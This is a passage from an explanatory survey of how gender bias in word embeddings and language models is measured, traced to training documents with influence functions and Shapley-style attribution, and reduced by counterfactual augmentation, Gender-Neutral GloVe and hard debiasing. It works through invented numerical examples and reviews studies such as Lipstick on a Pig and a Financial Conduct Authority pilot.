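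These figures seem to conflict with the poor results for the Bem traits. Even with "she" and "he", the word association measure had a kappa of only 0.35 for those traits, which corresponds to about two thirds correct. This is probably because crowd workers suggest the clearest examples they can think of, whereas the Bem traits are mostly abstract qualities from a questionnaire written in the 1970s. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that writers may seldom use the traits near words like "he" and "she". The tests seem to work well for strong, concrete stereotypes and badly for subtle ones.

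Agreement across many words is also better evidence than the score of any one word. A ranking of 50 occupations can be accurate overall even if "surgeon" is on the wrong side of zero. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the gender scores of occupations in the Google News vectors and in GloVe vectors trained on web pages. Random errors normally weaken a measure's correlation with other data, so a test that produced only noise could not give this result or the close match with employment statistics that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found.

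Part of the dispute is about what the tests are for. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) notes that WEAT was originally meant to show that word vectors reproduce the results of the Implicit Association Test. For that purpose, it was reasonable to take the word lists from psychology and test only whether an association exists. Researchers later used the score to predict bias, which the paper describes as "a somewhat muddy logical journey". This resembles what Suresh and Guttag call deployment bias, because people used a tool for something other than its intended purpose. An effect size of 1.2 is good evidence of an association if the words are well chosen, but it is poor evidence that the embedding is more biased than one with a score of 1.0.

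Newer measures mostly correct the geometry of the vectors. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) notes that cosine similarity is unreliable for vectors from language models because they spread out unevenly. Some researchers therefore project the vectors onto a few directions that isolate the meaning they want to study. Ono and colleagues instead even out the spread before running WEAT. They also mention ML-EAT, a 2024 variant by Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe that measures bias at several levels and checks for uneven spread. Evening out the spread removes one source of error, but Ono and colleagues' version still divides by the standard deviation, so it can't show how strong an association is. Its results also still depend on the seed words.

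## Tracing a bias score back to its source

A researcher who trusts a bias test may still want to know which texts produce a high score. Brunet and colleagues developed a method that estimates, for each document in a corpus, how much the score would change if that document were removed. This identifies individual articles, which comparisons between whole corpora can't do. But the method holds the algorithm and the test fixed, so it can't show how much of the score comes from the corpus, the algorithm or the test.

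### Removing one document at a time

Let w be the embedding trained on the whole corpus, w̃ the one trained without document p, and B a bias score such as the WEAT effect size. Brunet and colleagues define the differential bias of the document as

Δ_p B = B(w) − B(w̃)

If the score is 1.14 with an article and 1.13 without it (invented numbers), the article's differential bias is 0.01. The value is positive if the article raises the score and negative if it lowers it.

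The obvious way to find this number is to delete the document and retrain. The study's two corpora are Simple English Wikipedia, with 29,344 articles and 17 million words, and 20 years of the *New York Times*, with 1,412,846 articles and 976 million words. If one training run on the *Times* corpus took an hour, a separate run for each article would take about 160 years on one machine.

Even then the answers would be unclear, because a typical article's effect is close to zero and random variation between training runs hides it. Fixing the random seed doesn't fully solve the problem, because many programs split the work among several processor threads, which adds more randomness. Restricting them to one thread would make the experiments too slow.

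### Influence functions and a simplification for GloVe

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if a small part of its training data changed. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) traces them to statistical work by Hampel in 1974, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

Training ends when the loss is as small as the algorithm can make it, like a ball at the bottom of a valley. Deleting a document changes the shape of the valley slightly, so the ground under the ball now slopes. The slope divided by the curvature of the valley gives an estimate of how far away the new lowest point is. In a model with many parameters, the formula is:

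θ̃ ≈ θ* − (1/n) H⁻¹ Σ [∇L(z̃_k, θ*) − ∇L(z_k, θ*)]

θ* is the trained parameters, and θ̃ is the estimate of the new ones. The sum runs over the data points that change, each from z_k to z̃_k. The total number of data points is n, and ∇L is the slope of the loss. H is the Hessian, a table of the loss's curvature with a row and a column for every parameter.

For the newspaper corpus, GloVe has two vectors of 200 numbers and two extra terms for each of 213,687 words, or about 86 million parameters. The Hessian would have over seven quadrillion entries. Brunet and colleagues found that even Koh and Liang's faster way to do the calculation was too slow for a corpus of this size.

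They therefore made a simplifying assumption. Training adjusts all of GloVe's vectors and extra terms as usual, but the estimate lets only the main vectors w change and treats the neighbour vectors u and the extra terms b and c as constants. The part of the loss that concerns "physics" then depends on only one unknown, the main vector for "physics". The huge Hessian breaks up into a separate block of 200 by 200 numbers for each word i:

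H_i = Σ 2 f(X_ij) u_j u_jᵀ

The sum runs over the word's neighbours j, and f(X_ij) is the weight that GloVe gives to each pair. The new vector is

w̃_i ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹ [∇L(X̃_i) − ∇L(X_i)]

where X_i is the word's row of co-occurrence counts and X̃_i is the same row without the deleted document. The science and arts test uses only 32 words, so the program has to update only those of the 32 that appear in the document.

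A small invented example shows the calculation. Suppose that each word has a single number instead of 200, and that "astronomy" occurs 40 times near "he" (u = 1) and 10 times near "she" (u = −1). If both pairs have a weight of 1 and their extra terms add up to 3, training minimises

(w + 3 − log 40)² + (−w + 3 − log 10)²

The minimum is at w = 0.69. One article contains 8 of the 40 co-occurrences with "he". Without that article, the slope at 0.69 is 0.45 and the curvature is 4, so w should fall by 0.45 / 4 = 0.11, to 0.58. Retraining with counts of 32 and 10 also gives 0.58. The estimate matches because the loss is a parabola when u, b and c are constant. It is less exact in a real corpus, because deleting text also changes the weights of rare pairs and retraining would also move the neighbours' vectors.

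### Predictions against retraining

To check the method, Brunet and colleagues removed groups of articles large enough to have a visible effect. They chose the articles with the largest predicted effects in either direction, in groups of 10 to 1,000 for Wikipedia and 100 to 10,000 for the newspaper. They did this for the science and arts test and the test that compares musical instruments with weapons. After each removal, they trained five new embeddings and averaged the scores.

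The predictions explained 98.6% to 99.7% of the variation (r²) in the actual scores, depending on the corpus and test. Removing a targeted group of articles changed the score significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for groups of randomly chosen articles. The method underestimated the change when removing a group reversed the bias, but it still ranked the groups correctly.

Brunet and colleagues also tried a simpler way to find influential articles, calculating WEAT from a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead of from vectors. The table shows how much the GloVe science and arts score fell when they removed the Wikipedia articles that each method had picked out as raising it.

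| Articles removed | Chosen with PMI | Chosen with influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 40% |
| 30 | 23% | 57% |
| 100 | 50% | 147% |
| 300 | 67% | 187% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score changed sign, so that science words ended up closer to female terms. Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the GloVe score.

Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the GloVe score, under 1% of the newspaper corpus, also cut the score of vectors from a different algorithm, word2vec, from 1.35 to 0.11. The word2vec vectors solved analogies about as well as before. Brunet and colleagues had used only GloVe to choose the articles, so the drop in score is good evidence that the articles contain a pattern that both algorithms pick up.

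### The most influential articles

Most of the 50 most influential newspaper articles raised or lowered the score for understandable reasons. The one that raised it most was an obituary, "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory". Another, "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", reported an honour that nearly always went to men. Articles that lowered the score included interviews with female doctors and scientists, and several reports on oestrogen research. Even the most influential article changed the score by only about half a percent.

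The article that lowered the bias score second most was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition. It reports that astronomy treats women unfairly, but it makes the vectors look less biased because it puts words for women near words for science, so deleting it would raise the score. An article's differential bias measures its effect on word associations, which can be the opposite of what a reader would call the article's bias.

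A few results are harder to understand. A guide to events on Long Island mentioned an astronomy evening run by a group for women in science, yet it raised the bias score. Two or three articles seemed to have nothing to do with the subject.

Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms and some of the male or female terms. Such an article can still affect the bias score because it changes the vectors of the gender terms. If it uses "hers" near "telescope", it moves "hers" towards other words that occur near "telescope", including "astronomy". A search for sentences that contain both a science word and a gender word would miss these articles. The simplified method gives any article with none of the 32 test words a differential bias of exactly zero. This can also miss an article's influence, since retraining without it could still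 shift the vectors of neighbouring words.

Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". Brunet and colleagues noticed that "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their respective lists, and found that removing articles moved rare words more than common ones. The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 83% of the variation in how far it moved relative to the other test words. A few articles can supply much of the evidence about a rare word, and WEAT gives each word in a list equal weight.

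This makes it less surprising that 0.07% of the articles could reverse the score. The method looks for the articles with the most influence over 32 particular words, so the other 99.93% may also contain gender associations. A test with "biology" in place of "astronomy" would probably have produced a different list of articles. Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a WEAT score with a few well-chosen documents.

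### What a document's contribution leaves open

The contributions of all the documents don't add up to the bias score, although Brunet and colleagues write that differential bias "decomposes the total bias". Suppose every article in the corpus counted for 1% more. Co-occurrence proportions would stay the same, so the vectors and the score would hardly change. But for small changes, the effects of individual articles add up, so the total effect should be about 1% of the sum of their contributions. That sum must therefore be close to zero, with articles that raise the score offsetting those that lower it. The same problem appears with the 300 Wikipedia articles whose removal cut the score by 187%. If 187% were their share of the bias, the other articles would have to account for −87%.

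A list of influential articles also doesn't settle which type of bias the articles reflect. The obituaries of male astronomers may reflect a profession that admitted few women, which would be historical bias. Or the newspaper may have ignored women of equal distinction, which would make the corpus unrepresentative of astronomers. The method assigns an obituary the same number in either case, so telling the two apart requires information from outside the corpus.

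The number also holds only for one algorithm, one group of settings and one test. An article that is influential with one algorithm might have little effect with another, in which case its influence depends on both the text and the training. The method varies only the text, so it can't measure this dependence.

### Two causes that strengthen each other

Even an experiment that varied everything would not necessarily give a single answer. Suppose that a researcher has two corpora and two algorithms and measures the bias score for each combination (the numbers are invented):

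| | Plain algorithm | Altered algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced corpus | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Skewed corpus | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Going from the balanced corpus and plain algorithm to the skewed corpus and altered algorithm raises the score by 1.0. Changing the corpus first adds 0.4, and changing the algorithm then adds 0.6. Changing the algorithm first adds 0.2, and changing the corpus then adds 0.8. The corpus therefore accounts for 40% or 80% of the rise, depending on the order, and the data provide no basis for choosing one order over the other.

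The difference arises because the two changes strengthen each other. Separately they add 0.4 and 0.2, which makes 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 appears only when both are present. One common solution is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a group among its members. It averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders:

corpus: (0.4 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.6

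algorithm: (0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.4

These shares add up to 1.0, but they depend on the convention of dividing the joint effect equally. An engineer who can't change the corpus might reasonably attribute all of the joint effect to the algorithm, since a plain algorithm would have prevented it. Treating the test as a third factor would require eight measurements and an average over the six orderings of the factors.

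The calculation also needs a balanced corpus to start from, and researchers disagree about whether that means using "he" and "she" equally often for every occupation or in proportion to the real workforce. Randomly shuffled text isn't a neutral starting point, because frequent words still show a male bias in vectors trained on it.

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a corpus matching the workforce scores 0.4 with the plain algorithm and 0.9 with the altered one. Relative to this corpus, the skewed corpus adds only 0.1 with the plain algorithm and 0.2 with the altered one, so its Shapley value is 0.15 out of a total rise of 0.7. The algorithm now seems to be the main cause, although the skewed corpus and both algorithms have not changed.

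### Tracing stereotypes in language models

Recent work on language models has traced biases through much larger data sets, but it has the same limits. Developers pretrain most of these models on a huge corpus and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on smaller sets of examples, such as questions with good answers.

Influence functions work less well for large language models than they did for GloVe. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings. The curvature of the loss is hard to estimate in such large models, and fine-tuning may stop before the loss reaches its minimum. A change in a model's parameters also doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding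 change in its behaviour. GloVe avoids much of this difficulty because, under the simplification, each word has its own small block of parameters.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested such predictions on four language models. They used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that should most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then retrained the models with these examples either deleted or given double weight. The models' behaviour did not reliably change as predicted, and sometimes changed in the opposite direction.

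Related methods compare gradients, the directions in which individual examples push a model's parameters during training. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote the same questions in several answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice. Gradients for different tasks in the same kind of format had an adjusted cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with near zero for the same task in different kinds of format. A search for the source of a stereotype could therefore return examples that are similar only in format.

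Checking such results takes a lot of computing. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU hours to test its attributions by retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view of which data influenced a model, and that someone in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make.

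A bias may also have no single source. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency of models to repeat one answer when many would be acceptable. For example, a model asked for a random popular butterfly chose the monarch every time. They searched the public fine-tuning data for the sources of 1,590 such habits and could trace only a small fraction to a specific example. These habits are not social stereotypes, but stereotypes probably depend on even more texts, since so many sentences mention men, women and their jobs.

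*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models trained with the same settings on different pretraining data. Its two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to an alternative. A score of 50% means no overall preference. As in the two-by-two example, the effect of a change in the data depended on the rest of the data. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. On StereoSet, the same filter raised the score for both. Training on a mixture of two corpora could also produce a higher score than training on either alone.

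Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also examined ten training runs of a smaller model that differed only in their random seed, and the CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 3.94 points, more than the effect of the filter. They have stronger evidence that pretraining data matter in general. The model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence in a pair more strongly when that sentence's wording had a higher PMI in the corpus, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency. This correlation doesn't show how much of the preference would disappear if the wording were removed from the corpus.

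In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on each of two instruction data sets, with three random seeds for every combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, so Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source, though they don't calculate how much each stage contributes. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in their pretraining corpora, so "pretraining" here includes both the data and the algorithm, which a taxonomy would treat as separate causes.

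*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) is the closest equivalent to the work on occupations in embeddings. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words near 220 occupations in samples from Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, and in over three million texts written by OLMo models. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words in Dolma. The average distance from an even split was 25 percentage points in the corpus and 35 in the output of the model without fine-tuning, which they interpret as amplification. But they counted words differently in the two cases, discarding any generated text that contained both male and female words, which could make the output look more lopsided than the corpus.

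Their results also show why the baseline matters. In Dolma, healthcare support jobs were only one point from an even gender split, which counts as almost no bias by that standard, even though women hold most of these jobs. One fine-tuned model had the same average distance as the corpus, 25 points, but overrepresented women in most occupations, whereas the corpus overrepresented men.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in a newer model, OLMo 3, when it wrote stories about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The first stage of fine-tuning multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. Word counts in the data for that stage don't explain the shift, because female words were only 7.7% more common than male words and most of the 15 occupations studied appeared mainly with men. Part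 of the shift could come from the test, because the model without fine-tuning needed a differently worded prompt. After fine-tuning, the model made workers female more often than American labour statistics would suggest in all but the most male-dominated jobs. Gadhia and colleagues use those statistics as a reference point, not as a target, which leaves open whether the shift added a bias or corrected one.

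## What attempts to remove bias show about where it lies

Attempts to repair a bias can help locate its source, but a failed repair is easier to interpret than a successful one. Suresh and Guttag argue that a remedy has to match the source of the bias. In their hiring example, adding more CVs from women didn't help, which pointed to the managers' ratings. A repair that works at one stage of the embedding pipeline, however, may not show that the bias arose there. Suppose the managers' ratings make the hiring program score women ten points too low. The employer could close the gap by adding ten points to every woman's score, but the ratings would be as biased as before.

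### Swapping gendered words in the corpus

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation. The method copies the training text, replaces each gendered word in the copy with its counterpart, and trains the model on both versions. If the original text contains "she fixed the engine", the copy contains "he fixed the engine".

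In the earlier invented corpus, "nurse" occurs 60 times near "she" and 20 times near "he". After augmentation, it occurs 80 times near each. The counts become equal whether the original gap came from the real workforce, from a corpus full of old novels, or from writers who mention gender only when it surprises them. The success of augmentation therefore doesn't show whether the bias was historical, representation or reporting bias.

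Augmentation can't rule out the algorithm as a source of bias either. In the shuffled corpora of Valentini and colleagues, frequent words looked male, probably because "he" was more frequent than "she". Augmentation makes the two words equally frequent, so it should remove much of this effect, even though the effect arises only in training. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) similarly uses augmentation to reduce a bias that a privacy-protecting training method makes worse.

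A failure is also ambiguous, because gendered words are hard to swap correctly. "Her" sometimes becomes "him" and sometimes "his". "Queen Elizabeth" shouldn't become "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues' program leaves gendered words alone when they refer to a named person. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about a woman's hot flashes, which becomes one about a man going through the menopause. If a bias survives augmentation, training may have added it, or the program may have missed some of the words that indicate gender.

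Researchers are still developing counterfactual data augmentation for language models. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a two-sided version, which trains on both the original and the gender-swapped sentences, from a one-sided version, which trains only on the swapped ones.

### Confining gender to one number during training

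Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, left the corpus alone and changed the training. Their Gender-Neutral GloVe reserves the last number of each vector, w_g, for gender and tries to keep gender out of the remaining numbers, w_a. It minimises

J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is the ordinary GloVe loss. The other two terms are

J_D = −| Σ w_g over male words − Σ w_g over female words |

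J_E = Σ (v · w_a)² over neutral words

J_D decreases as words that are male by definition, such as "waiter", move away from words that are female by definition, such as "waitress", in the reserved dimension. J_E penalises neutral words for any gender in their other dimensions. The gender direction v is the average difference between male words and their female counterparts in those other dimensions, and the program recalculates it before each pass through the data.

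Zhao and colleagues trained the vectors on Wikipedia and measured how far occupation words extended along the line from "he" to "she". The average was 0.080 for ordinary GloVe and 0.052 for the new vectors. The number reserved for gender still includes stereotypes, with "doctor" and "housekeeper" leaning in opposite directions. Users can drop this number, or keep it for subjects such as medicine, where gender may be essential.

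The new vectors also separated definitions from stereotypes better than ordinary GloVe did. In each question of one test, the program had to pick the pair most like "he" and "she" from four pairs, including a definitional pair such as "waiter" and "waitress" and a stereotypical pair such as "doctor" and "nurse". It picked the definitional pair 97.7% of the time with the new vectors and 80.2% of the time with ordinary GloVe.

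This repair changes the training algorithm, but its success doesn't show that GloVe's algorithm caused the bias. The two new terms counteract any gender association, including one that ordinary training reproduces accurately from the corpus. They are a deliberate processing bias of the kind Danks and London describe.

### Removing a direction from finished vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues repair finished vectors. Their method, hard debiasing, starts from the gender direction g, a vector of length 1. It subtracts the part of each neutral word's vector that lies along g and rescales the rest to length 1:

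w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

In an invented example with two numbers per word, g is (1, 0), so the first number measures gender, and positive values are female. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), "she" is (0.8, 0.6) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity of "nurse" is 0.96 with "she" and 0.28 with "he". The part of "nurse" along g is (0.6, 0). Subtracting this leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1).

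"Nurse" now has no gender component, but its similarity is 0.6 with "she" and 0.8 with "he", because those two words also differ in their second number. Hard debiasing therefore has another step, which equalises such pairs:

she′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

he′ = ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

Here ν is the average of the two vectors with its component along g removed. The average is (0.1, 0.7), so ν is (0, 0.7), and the new vectors are about (0.71, 0.7) and (−0.71, 0.7). The similarity between "nurse" and either word is now 0.7.

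Someone also has to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick 218 gender-specific words, then trained a classifier on the vectors to find more. The classifier brought the total to 6,449 of the 3 million words and phrases in the Google News vectors, and they treated the rest as neutral.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that removing a direction can be equivalent to training on an unbiased corpus. By "unbiased" they mean that every other word has the same entry for "she" as for "he" in the algorithm's table of co-occurrence statistics. If the vectors reproduce this table exactly, and context vectors are proportional to word vectors, the gap between the two entries for "nurse" is a multiple of

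nurse · (she − he)

Removing the direction she − he from "nurse" makes this product zero, so the two entries become equal.

Real vectors don't meet these conditions exactly, because they reproduce the table only approximately. Bolukbasi and colleagues also rescale the vectors and remove only the main direction that their ten pairs share, and the proof covers neither step. But the theorem shows that editing the vectors can give the result that a balanced corpus would have given, so the success of the edit doesn't show whether the bias came from the corpus or from training.

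The proof covers only the word pairs the engineer chose. Removing the difference between "man" and "woman" doesn't guarantee that a word is equally close to "policeman" and "policewoman". It also leaves the word's links with other stereotyped words largely unchanged.

### What remains when the direction is gone

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested how much gender information remains in those links. They examined the hard-debiased Google News vectors and Gender-Neutral GloVe, leaving out words that are gendered by definition. They labelled the rest male or female by their position on the line from "he" to "she" in vectors without debiasing.

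In one test, they used a program to sort the repaired vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two clusters without using the labels. In another, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested whether it could predict the labels of the other 4,000. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had a male label and compared this count with the word's original gender score.

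| Test | Google News, original | Google News, hard-debiased | GloVe, ordinary | GloVe, gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Labels the classifier predicted correctly | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

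Finally, they ran three WEAT tests, comparing career with family, mathematics with arts, and science with arts. They used first names to stand for men and women, because the debiasing methods had already dealt with words like "he" and "girl". All three associations were still significant in both sets of debiased vectors, though the science and arts association was only just significant (p = 0.047) after hard debiasing.

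Adding a third number to the invented example shows how this can happen. Let "nurse" be (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), "receptionist" (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and "engineer" (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48). Removing the first number and rescaling gives (0, 0.8, 0.6), (0, 0.6, 0.8) and (0, −0.8, 0.6). The similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" hardly changes, from 0.97 to 0.96, and "engineer" is still far from both. The second number might reflect contexts about looking after people. A classifier can use it to recover a word's original gender association, even though it isn't part of the gender direction.

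Bolukbasi and colleagues called this problem indirect bias. They found that occupations such as "receptionist" and "waitress" were much closer to "softball" than to "football". By their measure, 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" came from the gender direction. After debiasing, the occupations closest to "softball" were mostly baseball terms. This looked promising, but it was a single example, and they acknowledged that they had no correct answer to compare it with.

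Gonen and Goldberg's results count against the claim that gender bias lies in a single direction. The evidence for that claim was that the ten word pairs share a main direction. This shows that the direction distinguishes "she" from "he" well, but stereotyped words could still differ from each other along other directions. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction can measure a word's gender association but doesn't determine it.

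But the high accuracies may overstate how much stereotyping remains. The most female words in the Google News test included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "training camp" and "knee surgery". The link between women and "breastfeeding" is not a stereotype, and a program that separates these two groups of words may partly be separating clothing and childcare from sport. The tests also used the most strongly gendered words, so typical words would probably be harder to classify.

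*The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) defends a simpler method that removes the gender direction from every word, including "she" and "he". The thesis holds that, unlike hard debiasing, this can't leave residual information among associated words. But both methods subtract much the same thing from "nurse" and "receptionist", so it is hard to see why the simpler one would separate them. The simpler method can also remove too much. *OSCaR* (2020) points out that a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to needs some gender associations, and proposes making two concepts, such as gender and occupation, independent of each other instead of deleting one.

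### The Financial Conduct Authority's pilot study

The Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, has tested hard debiasing on more than gender. In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) used six public models that firms might adopt. Three were sets of fixed word vectors (GloVe, word2vec and spaCy's). The other three, BERT, SBERT and GPT-2, normally process whole sentences, but the researchers gave them single words. They debiased each set of vectors for gender, then age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background, and compared the results on a shared vocabulary of 58,264 words.

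They began with 95 analogies, such as "man is to educated as woman is to…", and judged whether each answer was biased, nonsensical, or both.

| Embedding | Biased answers, before | Biased answers, after | Incorrect answers, before | Incorrect answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| word2vec | 19 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| spaCy | 24 | 37 | 26 | 53 |
| SBERT | 4 | 29 | 4 | 35 |
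| BERT | 16 | 41 | 53 | 87 |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 27 | 88 | 90 |

Debiasing increased the number of biased answers in every model. Biased answers about disability rose from 28 to 78, while those about gender fell from 15 to 14.

Part of the increase probably comes from how analogies are computed. After debiasing, GPT-2 returned "uncle" for every question about men and women, and spaCy returned "unemployed" for ten of the fifteen about rich and poor. Both words were on the researchers' lists for defining the bias directions. Hard debiasing removes the direction from neutral words but leaves it in the defining words, so an analogy that moves from "rich" to "poor" is likely to end at a defining word. The answer "unemployed" may therefore reflect the method more than any stereotype in the corpus.

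WEAT gave a more favourable result. Dwyer and colleagues tested ten stereotypes and found that hard debiasing generally weakened those that were significant before debiasing, such as the association of socioeconomic background with education. However, the association of age with responsibility got stronger in SBERT and GPT-2. They found no significant association between gender and work or family, even in the original word2vec vectors. They suspect this is because they used words like "he" and "she", whereas Caliskan and colleagues used first names.

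They also repeated the classifier test using a program that assigns each word the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. The program recovered the original gender label of 92% of words in the debiased GloVe vectors, and its accuracy was above 77% for every model and characteristic. One reason may be that the bias directions were poor summaries of the word pairs that defined them. Except in GPT-2, no direction explained more than 40% of the variation among its pairs.

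The same repair therefore made bias look worse when measured by analogies and mostly better when measured by WEAT, while a classifier could still detect it easily. Anyone who infers the source of a bias from a successful repair also has to rely on the test used to judge its success.

### Corpus repair and vector repair compared

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) compared changing the corpus to reduce bias before training with applying hard debiasing afterwards. They tested both methods with word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and on Gigaword, a collection of news articles.

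They also improved augmentation in two ways. Doubling a corpus produces unnatural text in which almost every word occurs an even number of times, so they swapped the gendered words in a random half of the documents instead. They objected to leaving gendered words unchanged when those words refer to a named person. If a text says that Tom is a powerful executive and calls him "he", the copy repeats the association between "he" and "executive". Their program therefore swaps first names too. It uses 2,500 male and 2,500 female names from American Social Security records, paired so that the two names in each pair are about equally common and equally specific to one gender.

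Hard debiasing lowered WEAT scores slightly more than swapping words and names in the corpus did, but swapping did more to break up the clusters of stereotyped words. Swapping reduced a measure of how well the clusters matched gender by 58% on Gigaword and 39% on Wikipedia. Hard debiasing with the same 5,000 names reduced it by only 11% and 1%.

Both repairs used the same names, so comparing them suggests that the clusters depend partly on which words occur near men's and women's names in the text. Swapping changes this pattern, while removing a direction afterwards mostly leaves it in place. Even after the swaps, a classifier recovered the original gender of 88.9% of the most gendered words on Wikipedia. Swapping can't affect sentences that contain no gendered words or names, so if "nurse" and "receptionist" have similar neighbours in such sentences, they will stay close.

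Some of what remains after debiasing may not be bias. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that "engineer" and "car" may both be associated with men, but their association with each other might have little to do with gender. Hard debiasing also removed gender information that the vectors should keep. On Gigaword, its best version got 27.1% of analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece" wrong, compared with 9.3% for the original vectors.

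Lu and colleagues found a case in which a failed attempt to remove bias does indicate its source. They studied a program for resolving pronouns that adjusts its word vectors during training. Removing the gender direction from the vectors before training lowered the program's bias by only 15%, while removing it both before and after training lowered the bias by 53%. The program must therefore have relearned the direction from its own training texts.

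Combining repairs can overcorrect. With both augmentation and bias removal after training, the same program went from favouring men by 2.74 points on its internal scale to favouring women by 2.03. Each repair had reduced the bias when used alone, so adding up their separate effects can't show how much of the bias came from each stage.

### The case for partial removal

Gonen and Goldberg write that these methods "should not be trusted for providing gender-neutral modeling". A method that fails this standard can still be enough for a particular application. The search engine ranks John's page above Mary's because computing terms are closer to "John" than to "Mary". If an engineer neutralises those terms and equalises "John" and "Mary", their pages get the same score, even though "nurse" is still close to "receptionist".

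First names have to be on the list for hard debiasing to work well on them. In Hall Maudslay and colleagues' Wikipedia vectors, hard debiasing lowered the effect size for the association between names and career or family from 1.88 to 1.67 without first names on the list, and to 0.85 with the 5,000 names included.

A program that learns to sort CVs from past hiring decisions is a harder case. It may never compare a name with a job title, but it can learn that applicants whose CVs contain certain words were seldom hired, and treat similar words the same way. Gonen and Goldberg consider this a more realistic danger than a sexist analogy, and the clusters that remain after debiasing make it possible.

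Bolukbasi and colleagues also answer the objection that people should "debias society rather than word embeddings". They argue that programs should at least not amplify society's biases, and that less biased programs might help reduce them slightly. They accept that a gender association can be a useful statistic in some applications but recommend erring on the side of neutrality.

That recommendation assumes that debiasing does little damage, as their benchmarks suggested, but the Financial Conduct Authority's analogy tests suggest it does more. Dwyer and colleagues suggest considering both the texts used to build an embedding and repairs to the finished vectors. They also suggest assessing whether a measured bias is likely to cause practical harm.

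## Embeddings produced by language models

Hard debiasing edits a fixed list of vectors, one for each word. Search and retrieval systems now mostly rely on text embedding models, which compute one vector for a whole passage. Developers usually build these from existing language models, so the pipeline is longer, and they often had no part in choosing the original training corpus.

### From words to passages

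A language model such as BERT also begins with a fixed list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). It splits a text into tokens, looks up their vectors, and passes them through a series of layers, 12 in the standard version of BERT. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the other tokens into each token's vector. The result is a contextual embedding, in which a word has a different vector in each sentence. For example, "nurse" has one vector in "the nurse took his pulse" and another in "she had to nurse the baby".

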